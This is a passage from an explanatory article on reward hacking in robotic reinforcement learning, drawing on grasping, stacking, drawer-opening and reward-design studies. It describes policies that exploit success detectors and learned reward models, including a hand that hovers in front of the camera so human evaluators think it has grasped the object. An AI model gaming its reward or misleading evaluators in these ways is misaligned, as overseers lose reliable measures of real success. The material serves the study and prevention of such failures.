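The reward function gave points for approaching, touching and lifting the object and for keeping it still near the hand. Guo and colleagues then scored each trained hand with a separate 60-second test, in which a force pulled on the object, changing direction at random and growing stronger every three seconds. The score was how long the object stayed off the table and beneath the hand. The winning design held the object for 99% of the test.

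The pulling test is most clearly useful for another hand, which Guo and colleagues evolved for five tasks at once. The hand lifted almost every object, so a test based only on height would have rated it highly, but it kept its grip under the pulling force for only a quarter of the test.

The evolutionary algorithm used the pulling test to choose which designs to develop further, so the test was not fully independent. (The paper's detailed account of the picking task gives the pulling test as the criterion, but its overview gives the average reward.) Over many generations, the search could favour shapes that suit this particular test. For example, a hand that trapped the object in a loose cage would pass without gripping it, because the score depended on where the object was.

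A pulling test in simulation uses the same contact physics as the training. If the simulated fingers have too much friction, that friction will also help them resist the pull. Only a test on a real hand can show whether the grip depends on that error.

Guo and colleagues therefore built the winning picker with 3D-printed parts and tested it ten times on each of 24 new objects. It had to lift each object off the table and hold it. It succeeded in 80% of attempts and picked up every object at least once except the heaviest, a 687 g container of salt. It was least reliable with round objects.

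The drop from 99% to 80% does not isolate the simulator's error, because in the real trials the objects were different, nobody pulled on them, and the policy no longer received the object's position. But these trials did not affect the training or the choice of design, so neither could have been tuned to them.

Real trials can also change which design looks usable. In a task of turning an object in the palm, an evolved hand with two working fingers averaged 3.66 radians per second in simulation, and a human-like hand averaged 2.09. In trials with 15 real objects, the evolved hand turned all 15, at an average of 1.39 radians per second. The human-like hand, using a policy trained in the same way, turned at most one, very slowly.

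## Real robot arms: success judged by cameras and finger gaps

A person can judge a few hundred test grasps by watching them, but training a real arm can take hundreds of thousands of attempts, so a program has to judge those. In a simulator, the program can look up the object's height. On real hardware it usually can't, so designers write a *success detector*, a test that uses joint sensors or camera images to infer whether the robot has picked something up.

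### The gap between closed fingers

Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, collected about 800,000 grasp attempts at Google in two months, with between 6 and 14 arms working at any time. People only had to switch the system on and change the objects in the bins. The simpler of their two detectors used the gripper's own position sensor:

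1. The gripper closes its fingers at the chosen spot.
2. The program reads how far apart the fingers are.
3. If the reading is above 1 cm, something has presumably stopped the fingers from closing, and the program records a success.

This test often missed thin objects, which let the fingers close almost completely.

Levine and colleagues used the recorded successes and failures to train a neural network to predict, from a camera image and a proposed movement, how likely the movement was to end in a grasp. The robot then chose the movements with the highest predicted chance of success. They describe this as a type of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, although the match is exact only when the robot makes a single decision before closing its fingers.

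Reward hacking could arise in such a system if some movement regularly caused the detector to record a failed grasp as a success. The network would learn to predict success for that movement, and the robot would choose it more often. Levine and colleagues do not report this. When grasped objects were put back in the bin, their robot failed in 20% of 100 attempts, compared with 35% for a hand-designed system and 69% for random movements.

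### Comparing two pictures of the bin

To catch the thin objects, Levine and colleagues added a test that ignores the fingers:

1. After the grasp attempt, the arm moves out of the camera's view, still holding anything it has picked up.
2. The camera photographs the bin.
3. The robot opens its gripper over the bin to drop whatever it holds.
4. The camera takes a second photograph, and the program subtracts one image from the other.
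5. If the difference is above a threshold, an object must have fallen into the bin, and the program records a success.

In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) used this image test for full reinforcement learning on seven arms. They gathered 580,000 grasps in about 800 robot hours over four months. The robot received a reward of 1 if it ended the episode with an object in its gripper above a certain height, and 0 otherwise. It also received a penalty of 0.05 for each step before the end, to encourage quick grasps, and episodes lasted at most 20 steps.

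Both detectors can make mistakes in either direction. The two papers observed only some of these, and the rest follow from how the tests work:

| Detector | Event | Wrong label | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger gap | The robot lifts a thin object | Failure | Observed by Levine and colleagues |
| Finger gap | A soft object squashes to less than 1 cm | Failure | Inferred |
| Finger gap | The fingers jam against the bin or an object they cannot lift | Success | Inferred |
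| Finger gap | A worn or dirty gripper no longer closes fully | Success | Inferred |
| Images | The robot lifts an object, but the images look too similar | Failure | Observed by Kalashnikov and colleagues, who suggest small objects as the cause |
| Images | The dropped object bounces out of the bin | Failure | Inferred |
| Images | Another object rolls over between the two photographs | Success | Inferred |
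| Images | The lighting changes between the two photographs | Success | Inferred |
| Images | An object hangs from one finger and then falls off | Success | Inferred |

Levine and colleagues do not say how they combined the tests, but the image test could catch successful grasps of thin objects that the finger test missed only if passing either test was enough. That rule also lets through false successes from both tests. If the finger test wrongly passed 2% of failed grasps and the image test 3%, and their errors were independent, about 5% of failed grasps would count as successes. Requiring both tests would cut this to 0.06%, but successful grasps of thin objects would count as failures again.

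False successes do the most damage early in training. Suppose a robot at that stage succeeds in 200 of 1,000 attempts and the detector wrongly records 5% of the 800 failures as successes. Then 40 of the 240 recorded successes, or one in six, are false. Once the robot succeeds in 960 of 1,000 attempts, the same detector produces only two false successes, unless the policy has learned to cause them.

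### What the 96% success rate includes

Kalashnikov and colleagues tested their best policy on objects it had not trained on, with 102 attempts on each of the seven arms. It succeeded in 96% of attempts, compared with 78% for the earlier method of Levine and colleagues. Kalashnikov's team then examined 28 recorded failures and found that three had actually succeeded. If those 28 were all the failures among the 714 attempts, which fits the reported rate, correcting the three labels would raise the success rate from 96.1% to 96.5%.

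They rechecked the failures but report no such check of the roughly 686 successes. If even 1% of those successes were false, those about seven attempts would more than cancel the correction. So the audit shows that the detector sometimes missed a real grasp, but not how often a failed attempt earned the reward.

The image test was stricter than a height measurement in one respect, because the robot had to keep hold of the object while the arm moved away. Many of the failures involved a soft toy octopus. The robot picked it up by a tentacle and ended the episode, but the toy slipped out as the arm continued to rise. A detector that checked only whether the octopus had left the bin floor would have recorded a success. Kalashnikov and colleagues note that the robot could have lifted the toy higher before ending the episode, to get better evidence that the grip was secure.

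The time penalty also helped, raising the success rate from 53% to 63% among policies that used only the camera image. Reducing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7, another way to favour quick grasps, lowered the rate to 28%.

A penalty for each step can also encourage giving up, as with the negative rewards for the five-fingered hand described earlier. If a grasp takes ten steps, the penalties for the first nine total 0.45. Ending the episode immediately incurs no penalty, so without discounting, a grasp is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 45%. With a discount factor of 0.9, that threshold rises to about 79%. Kalashnikov and colleagues do not report policies that gave up, and their 96% success rate is well above both thresholds.

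### A reward for pushing

When objects are packed tightly together, a gripper may have no room for its fingers. Zeng, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Synergies between Pushing and Grasping with Self-supervised Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let a robot choose between grasping an object and giving it a 10 cm push. They set these rewards:

- **Grasp:** 1 if the distance between the fingers after the attempt indicated that they held something.
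- **Push:** 0.5 if the push changed the scene by more than a threshold. The program compared two height maps made with an overhead depth camera.

The push reward did not depend on whether the push made grasping easier.

Let $p$ be the chance that the best available grasp succeeds and $q$ the chance that a push visibly changes the scene. An agent that considers only the next reward will push if

$$0.5\,q > p$$

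A push against a pile of blocks nearly always moves something, so $q$ is close to 1. The agent then prefers pushing whenever its chance of a successful grasp is below one half.

Looking further ahead helps only if pushing improves the later grasps. Zeng and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.5. If we ignore that the objects eventually run out, pushing forever is worth $0.5/(1-0.5) = 1$, and attempting a grasp at every step is worth $2p$, where $p$ is the chance that a grasp succeeds. Pushing is still worth more when $p$ is below one half. But if one push raises the success rate of all later grasps from 20% to 80%, pushing once and then grasping is worth $0.5 + 0.5 \times 1.6 = 1.3$, more than only pushing or only grasping.

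For comparison, Zeng and colleagues trained a reactive policy that considered only the immediate result of each action and did not use the rewards of 1 and 0.5. One network predicted whether a grasp would succeed, another predicted whether a push would change the scene, and the robot took the action with the higher predicted probability. This favours pushing even more than the calculation above. If a push had a 90% chance of moving something and a grasp had a 70% chance of succeeding, the robot would push, although the original rewards would favour the grasp by 0.7 to 0.45.

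They compared three policies in simulation, with 30 objects dropped at random on a table:

| Policy | Runs in which it picked up everything | Successful grasp attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping only | 90.9% | 55.8% |
| Reactive pushing and grasping | 54.5% | 59.4% |
| Pushing and grasping with lookahead | 100% | 67.7% |

Zeng and colleagues think the reactive policy did badly because it kept pushing objects until they left the work area, which was 44.8 cm across, so a few pushes could push a block out of it. This is reward hacking because the policy had learned to assign value to any visible change, and it could produce change by pushing objects out of reach without picking anything up.

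The success rate per grasp would not have shown the problem. It was higher than that of the policy that could only grasp, probably because a robot that pushes whenever grasping looks difficult attempts fewer difficult grasps.

Zeng and colleagues separately tested the value of looking ahead by lowering their method's discount factor from 0.5 to 0.2. In 11 difficult simulated arrangements, this reduced the share of completed runs only from 82.7% to 79.1%, while the reactive policy completed 48.2%. A discount factor of 0.2 still gives the next grasp some weight, so the test does not measure performance without lookahead.

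Without the push reward, the policy with lookahead learned more slowly, but its grasp success still reached 70 to 80%, only slightly below the version with the reward. Its pushes also became more useful over time, because they now earned reward only through later grasps. The push reward mainly reduced the amount of practice needed, which matters on a physical arm.

The version with the bonus learned on a real arm in about 5.5 hours. In seven difficult arrangements of tightly packed blocks, it picked up everything in 71.4% of runs, compared with 42.9% for a grasping-only policy. Zeng and colleagues did not report trying the reactive policy on the real arm, so the evidence that it pushed objects off the table comes only from simulation.

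### No reward for undoing progress

Hundt, Killeen and colleagues (2020), in *Good Robot!*, extended this approach to building stacks and rows of four cubes. Their simplest reward gave the robot 1 for each successful grasp or placement and 0.1 for each successful push. A placement counted as successful if it made the stack taller or the row longer.

In one training run with this reward, the robot kept picking up the same object and putting it down in the same place. Its grasps succeeded 99% of the time, but it completed no stacks or rows. Hundt and colleagues point out that the reward did not discourage taking a cube from the top of a stack. If the robot did this, it earned 1 for removing the cube and another 1 for putting it back.

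Repeatedly removing and replacing the top cube could even have been the best policy for that reward. The robot earns 1 per action whether it does this or builds the stack. If completing the stack ends the episode, the robot can earn more by continuing to remove and replace the cube, so more training would not have helped.

Hundt and colleagues therefore measured progress, for example as the height of the stack divided by the target height. If an action reduced this fraction, the robot got no reward for it, even if the action was a perfect grasp. During training, they also reset the scene after such an action. A further version multiplied each reward by the progress so far. For a robot with a stack of two cubes and a target of four, the rewards are:

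| Action | Simplest reward | No reward for lost progress | Reward also multiplied by progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a loose cube | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Place it on the stack | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Take the top cube off the stack instead | 1 | 0, then reset | 0, then reset |
| Put that cube back | 1 | Not possible after the reset | Not possible after the reset |

Without the reset, the robot would earn nothing for removing the cube but 1 for replacing it, so it could still collect rewards indefinitely by repeating the two actions. As in the bicycle example, the designer could also prevent this by subtracting 1 when the robot removes the cube. Hundt and colleagues deliberately avoided punishment and compared their method to training a dog by withholding treats.

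The combined results for simulated stacks and rows were:

| Training method | Trials completed | Fewest possible actions as a share of actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest reward | 13% in the best case | 3% or less, as it took over 200 actions |
| No reward for lost progress, with resets | 94% | 23% |
| Reward also multiplied by progress | 97% | 45% |
| The same, with hopeless actions ruled out | 99% | 50% |

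The last row adds a rule that stops the robot from trying actions that are certain to fail, such as closing its gripper on empty space. The training algorithm also treats these actions as examples with zero reward. The largest improvement came from withholding rewards and resetting the scene, but Hundt and colleagues introduced those two changes together, so it is unclear from the 94% how much each contributed.

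A robot could still exploit the rule by repeatedly picking up a loose cube and setting it down on the table, earning 1 for each grasp without reducing the height of the stack. Multiplying by progress makes this less rewarding when the stack is low but does not prevent it. The high completion rates suggest that it was not a serious problem in practice.

The weight for pushing also mattered. With the final method in the table, raising it from 0.1 to 1 cut the share of completed trials from 99% to 27%. The earlier calculation may explain the drop. If pushes nearly always move something, a short-sighted robot with a push reward of 0.1 pushes only when its chance of a successful grasp is below 10%. With a reward of 1, pushing is almost always at least as good as grasping.

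### Stacking with real arms

Every simulation-trained stacking policy that Hundt and colleagues tested on a real arm completed all its trials. A policy trained on the real arm completed 82%. They suggest that the simulation-trained policies transferred well because they relied mainly on depth images, which differ less between simulation and reality than colour images do. A simulation-trained policy for clearing a table by pushing and grasping did not transfer successfully.

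A robot can also briefly stack objects by accident. In *Beyond Pick-and-Place*, Lee, Devin and colleagues (2021) had real robot arms place a red object on a blue one, using objects with slanted sides or many faces that easily slid or rolled off. The arms had 20 seconds, and an attempt counted only if, at the end, the red object was above the blue one with their centres vertically aligned within set limits. Lee and colleagues chose to check at the end to exclude cases in which the red object passed over the blue one and then fell off.

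The alignment condition can reject a stack that a person would accept, because a block resting securely but too far to one side would count as a failure. Lee and colleagues say that lining up the centres was the main difficulty for one pair of rectangular blocks. These false failures do not reward the robot for leaving the task undone.

### How often recent detectors are wrong

Researchers still use coded tests on real robots. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) count an object as grasped if the gripper cannot close to its commanded position. An attempt succeeds if the object counts as grasped and the hand is more than 7 cm high. The height requirement excludes cases where the fingers have jammed on something at table level. But it uses the height of the hand rather than the object, so fingers caught on a raised edge could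 still pass.

A many-fingered hand has no single gap that shows whether it is holding something. *Learning Gentle Grasping Using Vision, Sound, and Touch* (2025) instead trained a simple statistical model to classify grasps as successes or failures from how far each fingertip had moved. The robot made 1,500 grasps in 25 hours, and 749 ended up labeled successful. People inspected the attempts and corrected some labels by hand, which would be much harder with the 580,000 grasps of *QT-Opt*.

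*Temporal Visuo-Tactile Learning for Dexterous Grasp Stability* (2026) reports an unusually large check of such a detector. A robot hand closed on an object, lifted it by 10 cm and held it for three seconds. A program located the object in a camera image, estimated its height from a depth image, and recorded a stable grasp if the object had risen by at least 5 cm. If the hand hid the object from the camera, the program instead judged the grasp using a model based on fingertip positions.

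These labels agreed with people's judgements in 9,234 of 10,000 trials. The agreement rate alone does not show how many of the 766 errors were failed grasps that the detector accepted. In reinforcement learning, those errors are worse than rejecting good grasps, which only wastes some practice, because they reward failure. Here, the labels were used to train a model to predict whether a grasp would hold, not to reward a policy.

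A detector's error rate can also change once a policy trains against it. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, points out that such training changes the attempts being judged. Suppose a detector wrongly accepts one failed grasp in a hundred, always when the fingers jam on the rim of the bin. If the policy learns to jam them there, the detector will be wrong far more often, even though its code is the same. An audit is therefore more informative if people repeat it on attempts from the trained policy and check the recorded successes as well as the failures.

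False successes can be hard to find afterwards in the robot's own sensor records. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures* (2026) tested this in simulation on two tasks, using only episodes that the robot had marked as successful. Joint measurements helped separate true successes from false ones, but the speed differences that distinguished them were only about one part in a thousand. A noiseless simulator can measure differences that small, but a real robot's sensors could not. Researchers now also train models to judge success from camera images. However, *CriticHack* (2026) found that training a drawer-opening policy against such a model made the policy open the wrong drawer more often, even as its success rate rose.

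## Rewards learned from human judgement and images

In all the cases so far, a person wrote the rule for rewarding the robot. Researchers can instead train a *learned reward model*, usually a neural network, on human judgements or example images, so nobody has to choose a reference point on a brick or a height threshold. But the learned reward is still only a proxy for what people want, and robots have learned to exploit the model's mistakes too.

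### The hand in front of the camera

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots using the judgements of people who watched short videos of the robots. One robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hover between it and the camera, so that it looked to the evaluators as if the hand had grasped the object.

The first-hand account is a short passage in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The accompanying paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), explains the training method but does not mention the hand. People often cite the case alongside the flipped Lego brick, as Krakovna and colleagues do in their essay, but the cause was different because the hand's reward came from human judgement, not a hand-engineered formula.

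The illusion works because an object's size in a picture is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera, so a small gap changes it only slightly. If the camera is 1 metre from the object and the hand hovers 10 cm in front of it, the hand looks only 11% larger than it would at the object itself ($1/0.9 \approx 1.11$). An evaluator who sees a plain simulated scene for a second or two could easily miss that difference.

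### How comparisons became a reward

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time:

1. The policy practised and learned to maximise the reward predicted by a neural network.
2. A program chose pairs of clips from this practice, each one to two seconds long, and a person picked the better clip, called a tie or said that they could not tell.
3. The reward network adjusted its predictions to fit the person's choices.

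To connect rewards with choices, they assumed that the chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the total predicted rewards for the two clips. If the totals are equal, the chance is 50%. If A's total is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%.

Suppose people prefer a clip of a real grasp to one of an empty hand 88% of the time, and prefer a clip of a hand hovering in front of the object just as often because it looks like a grasp. The network will give both kinds of clip a total reward about 2 higher than the empty-hand clip. Grasping then earns the policy no more reward than hovering, which is easier to learn. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless evaluators by assuming that 10% of answers were random, but this does not correct for an illusion that consistently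 fools people.

Evaluators also cannot judge what a video does not show. Christiano and colleagues removed a penalty for large joint torques from the standard rewards for some of the simulated tasks, because a viewer cannot see torque. For the same reason, a clip of a robot holding something may not show whether its grip is firm or about to slip.

Despite these limits, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks with 700 comparisons. It also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. OpenAI reports that a reward formula it spent two hours writing produced a less elegant backflip.

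People had to keep giving feedback during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward network learned only part of what mattered. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. As a policy improves, it reaches situations that did not appear in the early clips, and the network has to extrapolate to estimate their value.

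More feedback of the same kind would not have helped with the hand, because the evaluators would have kept making the same mistake. OpenAI instead added thick white lines to the scene to help them judge depth, and reports that this fixed the problem. OpenAI does not say how reliably the hand grasped afterwards. In their retelling, Dharna and colleagues point out that the evaluators saw the hand from only one angle, so a second camera might also have worked.

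### A classifier that was certain and wrong

A person can also supply pictures of the finished task. A network called a classifier learns to distinguish these from pictures of unfinished attempts, and the robot's reward is the classifier's estimate of the probability of success. Singh and colleagues developed this approach for real robot arms in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019). They wanted to avoid building a separate vision system just to compute the reward, since an end-to-end policy is meant to make such a system unnecessary.

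Robohub's article *End to end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* shows how this approach can fail. A robot had to push a green object onto a red marker. The classifier gave a success probability of 1.0, but the robot had not done so. It had learned to move its arm in a peculiar way that the classifier had not encountered in training. A classifier for grasps could fail in the same way.

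A success probability of 1.0 reflects only how the network generalizes from its training examples. If none of the failed examples includes an arm in a strange pose, the network has not been trained to give that pose a low score. Like the success detectors on real arms, the classifier may look accurate until a policy is trained against it.

Singh and colleagues address this by having the program question a person during training. The program picks out the states that the classifier scores as most likely to be successes, asks whether the robot has finished the task, and adds the answers to the classifier's training examples. If the person says no, the classifier learns to give that state and similar ones a lower score.

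Asking about the highest-scoring states makes good use of the person's time. Suppose the robot has produced 10,000 images, 20 of which are false successes with very high scores, and the person will answer 50 questions. Fifty images chosen at random would have about a 10% chance of including any of the 20, while the 50 highest-scoring images may include all of them.

With this method, real robots learned to arrange objects, place books and drape cloth in one to four hours of practice. But the person answering the program's questions must still be able to recognise success, and might well have answered yes if it had shown them the hand hovering in front of the object.

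### Opening the wrong drawer

Singh and colleagues trained a classifier for each task. Newer reward models are meant to handle many tasks, and they often build on *vision-language models*, networks trained on both images and text. The model receives pictures of the robot's attempt and a written instruction, and outputs a score. In *CriticHack*, the drawer-opening study mentioned earlier, Luo and colleagues (October 2026) tested three of these reward models:

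- **Robometer** looks at eight frames of an attempt and estimates the probability that the robot has succeeded by the last one.
- **RoboReward-8B** looks at the same frames and gives a score from 1 to 5.
- **LIV** measures how closely the final picture matches the instruction.

In the main experiment, a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. Luo and colleagues counted an attempt as a *wrong-object failure* if the robot failed at the task but opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. They took these measurements from the simulator, which the reward models could not access. For comparison, they also trained policies on the simulator's own measure of task progress.

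| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Opened only the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17% | 14% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23% | 26% |
| Simulator's measure of completion | 31% | 16% |

Wrong-object failures increased under both learned rewards, but the success rate alone did not show this. The effect also appeared on a real arm, tested in 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8% to 24% after training with Robometer, compared with 10% after training on the simulator's measure.

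LIV was used in a more restricted set of experiments, where training was limited to selecting from 24 fixed sequences of random numbers that the policy turned into movements. Wrong-object failures still increased in 11 of the 20 training runs with Robometer or LIV.

### Why a nearly accurate reward model made things worse

At the start, Robometer scored opening the right drawer slightly above opening the wrong one. Its average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts together. Training encouraged opening the wrong drawer because it scored much higher than most of the original policy's attempts, which achieved very little.

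Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about training that keeps a policy close to its original behaviour. If $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the original probability of an attempt $\tau$ and $r(\tau)$ is its reward, the best policy makes that attempt with probability

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy change more. At first, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all the outcomes it can replace.

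We can apply the formula to the drawer results. Of the original attempts, 17% were successes, 14% were wrong-object failures, and 69% were other failures, which had an average score of about 0.18. If every attempt gets the average score for its type and $\beta = 0.5$, a value chosen for illustration, successes rise to 30%, wrong-object failures rise to 23%, and other failures fall to 47%. This is close to what happened in training, although the formula only approximates the method Luo and colleagues used.

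The usual test of a reward model's accuracy did not reveal the danger. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. For Robometer, this was a respectable 85%. But against wrong-object failures alone it was only 54%, barely better than a coin toss. Those were 17% of all failures, and successes outscored the other 83% of failures about 91% of the time:

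$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$$

The many easy cases therefore hid the few difficult ones. Luo and colleagues also changed the instruction to name the upper drawer and rescored the same attempts. Robometer still gave higher scores to those that opened the middle drawer. It could apparently detect a drawer being opened, but not whether it was the one named in the instruction.

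### Predicting the problem before training

In another task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a second cube of nearly the same colour lay nearby. The original policy tended to choose a cube by its position. When it stacked the wrong cube, it usually didn't stack the right one as well, so Luo and colleagues compared the scores of the two outcomes directly.

Robometer scored stacks higher when they used the cube from one position, whichever cube that was. When the wrong cube was there, stacks made with it averaged 0.67 and correct stacks averaged 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would favour the wrong cube, and stacks made with it rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. When they swapped the cubes, the same preference favoured the right one. Training then eliminated the wrong stacks and raised the success rate above 80%. Testing only that arrangement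 would have made Robometer look very reliable.

They recommend checking a reward model before using it by running the original policy, labelling each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and comparing the average scores of the three groups. This took between 120 and 512 attempts in their experiments, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. The check was right in all nine of their main studies, although they made two of the predictions after training.

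### Putting the other objects back

The check also led to a repair. After each simulated attempt, a program copied the state of the scene, returned every object the instruction did not name to its starting position, and produced new pictures for Robometer to score. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, that drawer appeared closed in the new pictures, so the robot got little credit. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19.

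In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had risen to 69%, policies trained with the corrected reward made no wrong stacks, and their success rate rose from 19% to 82%. On the drawer task, the corrected reward did as well as the simulator's own measure, with 31% successes and 16% wrong-object failures. When Luo and colleagues made new pictures without moving the objects back, wrong-object failures still increased, so the improvement came from returning the objects, not from the new pictures.

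A simpler rule, giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moves, failed on the drawer task. The robot often nudged the other drawers while opening the right one, so the rule also denied reward to successful attempts. A designer could permit small movements, but would then have to set a threshold by hand again.

The repair requires a simulator during training, since a real robot cannot easily put everything back before each picture. It also ignores side effects. If the robot opens both drawers, the corrected pictures show only the middle one opened, so the robot can still get a high score. Ignoring side effects is acceptable for this task but would be a poor way to train a robot to take one glass from a crowded shelf.

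### Credit for looking nearly finished

Models can also misjudge whether a task was completed, even when the robot handles the right object. *RoboReward* (2026), which introduced the reward model of that name, gives examples of mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for robotics. The model gave only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed. It gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but ended the attempt still holding it above the towel. A policy trained on scores like the second could learn to stop just before letting go, much like the robot that held on to its Lego brick.

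*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that vision-language reward models can give contradictory rewards to the same recorded movement when someone rephrases the instruction. A reward formula based on an object's height does not depend on how the instruction is worded.

Some reward models estimate how far the robot has progressed through a task. In *RARM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several of these models on a successful and a failed attempt at folding cloth. For each model, they gave a reward of 1 whenever the estimated progress reached a new high.

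| Model | Reward for the failed attempt, as a share of the reward for the successful one |
|---|---|
| GVL | 97% |
| Robometer | 88% |
| RoboDopamine | 84% |
| VIP | 82% |
| RARM, their own model | 50% |
| RARM without its confidence test | 189% |

RARM compares short clips of the robot's attempt with clips from one successful demonstration. It finds the closest match and measures how far through the demonstration that clip occurs. The robot receives a reward only if the match is close enough and the progress is greater than before. If the robot crumples the cloth into a shape that isn't in the demonstration, the match should be poor and earn nothing. Without this confidence test, the failed attempt earned nearly twice as much as the successful one.

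This comparison covers only one example, and even with the test, the failed attempt received half as much reward as the successful one. The training results are more encouraging. After 30 practice attempts on a real arm, a policy trained with RARM picked up an eraser in 17 of 30 trials, compared with 9 of 30 for a policy rewarded only for success.

### Comparing the errors

A hand-engineered reward fails when its designer assumes something that isn't always true, such as that a brick can rise only if the arm is holding it. Learned rewards fail for different reasons. The examples may not cover what the robot does, or the camera may not capture information needed to judge the grasp, such as depth or grip strength. More data can help with missing examples, but not with information that is missing from every image.

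Errors in a written reward are also easier to find than errors in a learned one. Anyone with the formula and the dimensions of the brick can work out on paper when flipping it will earn a reward. A reader can check reward code written by a language model in the same way. But nobody could have worked out from Robometer's billions of parameters that it would give higher scores to cubes stacked from one side of the table. Luo and colleagues had to score actual attempts to discover this.

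Which kind of reward works better depends largely on what a computer can measure. A simulator can measure exactly how far a drawer has opened, and in the drawer experiment a reward based on that distance produced more successes and fewer wrong-object failures than either learned reward. A good backflip is easier to recognise than to define, so the reward learned from human comparisons worked better for that task. Grasping is in between, because height is easy to measure but a secure hold is not, and the fingers often hide the points of contact from the camera.

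Luo and colleagues combined the two kinds on a second drawer layout, multiplying Robometer's score by the output of a small classifier trained on 384 labelled attempts. The success rate rose from 23% to about 39%, compared with 31% for Robometer alone. The classifier's labels came from the simulator's test of how far the drawer had opened, so a hand-written rule still defined success.

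## Why revising a reward by hand often leaves a loophole

When designers catch a robot exploiting a reward they wrote, they usually change the formula and train again. The change tends to stop the behaviour they saw, but the new policy may exploit the revised reward in another way.

### The cycle of training and patching

Designing a reward by trial and error goes roughly like this:

1. The designer writes a formula.
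2. The robot trains on it, usually in simulation.
3. The designer watches the trained policy.
4. If the robot does something unwanted, the designer adds a term or changes a threshold or weight.
5. The robot trains again, and the designer goes back to step 3.

At step 3, the designer sees only the behaviour the robot happened to learn, which in the Lego study was flipping the brick. While flipping worked, training gave the robot no incentive to try standing the brick on end, so watching the robot would not have shown the designer that this might pass the height test too.

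Occasional exploits are also easy to miss. If a policy exploits the reward in 5% of episodes, a designer who watches 20 episodes has a 36% chance of seeing no exploit ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). If the exploit occurs in 1% of episodes, the designer would have to watch about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A term added to fix a reward can create a new loophole. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey about training language models, observes that every extra shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit. The same happens with robots. In the cube-grasping experiment by Hu and colleagues, a penalty on the cube's speed helped train hands that never touched the cube.

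An extra term can also spoil learning without creating a loophole. Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*, give the example of a reward for pushing an object to a target:

$$r = -d + \begin{cases} b & \text{if the robot is touching the object} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the object's distance from the target and $b$ is a bonus for touching it. The test used a simulated point that had to move to a target with the object already attached, so it received the bonus at every step. The point learned well with a bonus of 1 and worse with a bonus of 10, because the larger bonus made differences in distance small compared with the total reward. The bonus was the same everywhere, so it did not favour any position. A designer who saw only the failures might add another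 term to correct them, although a smaller bonus would have been enough.

### An experiment with thirty reward designers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They then observed 30 people who each had an hour to design a reward, with a small bonus for finishing in the top ten. All 30 had used reinforcement learning in research or passed an in-depth course on it, and 17 were PhD students.

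In the task, which did not involve grasping, a simulated agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it was not hungry. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

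The participants could have used the true score as the reward, since every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97% added shaping, and 53% submitted a reward that did not encode the task, meaning that for at least one placement of the food and water, the best policy for their reward kept the agent fed for less time than the best policy for the true score. Most of the rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners and failed when they were in opposite ones.

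One participant's reward shows how this happened:

| State of the agent | True score per step | Participant's reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 1 | 1 |

The participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, being hungry and thirsty was worst, and quenching thirst mattered more than eating. The best policy for this reward was to drink indefinitely, even though the ranking sounds sensible. An agent that stays beside the water and keeps drinking can collect up to 60 over the episode without ever eating, while leaving for the food risks a long, thirsty walk back at −1 per step.

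Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants judged how good each state was, while only 30% remarked on how rewards add up over time. The reward for the Lego robot that would not let go of its brick had the same weakness.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

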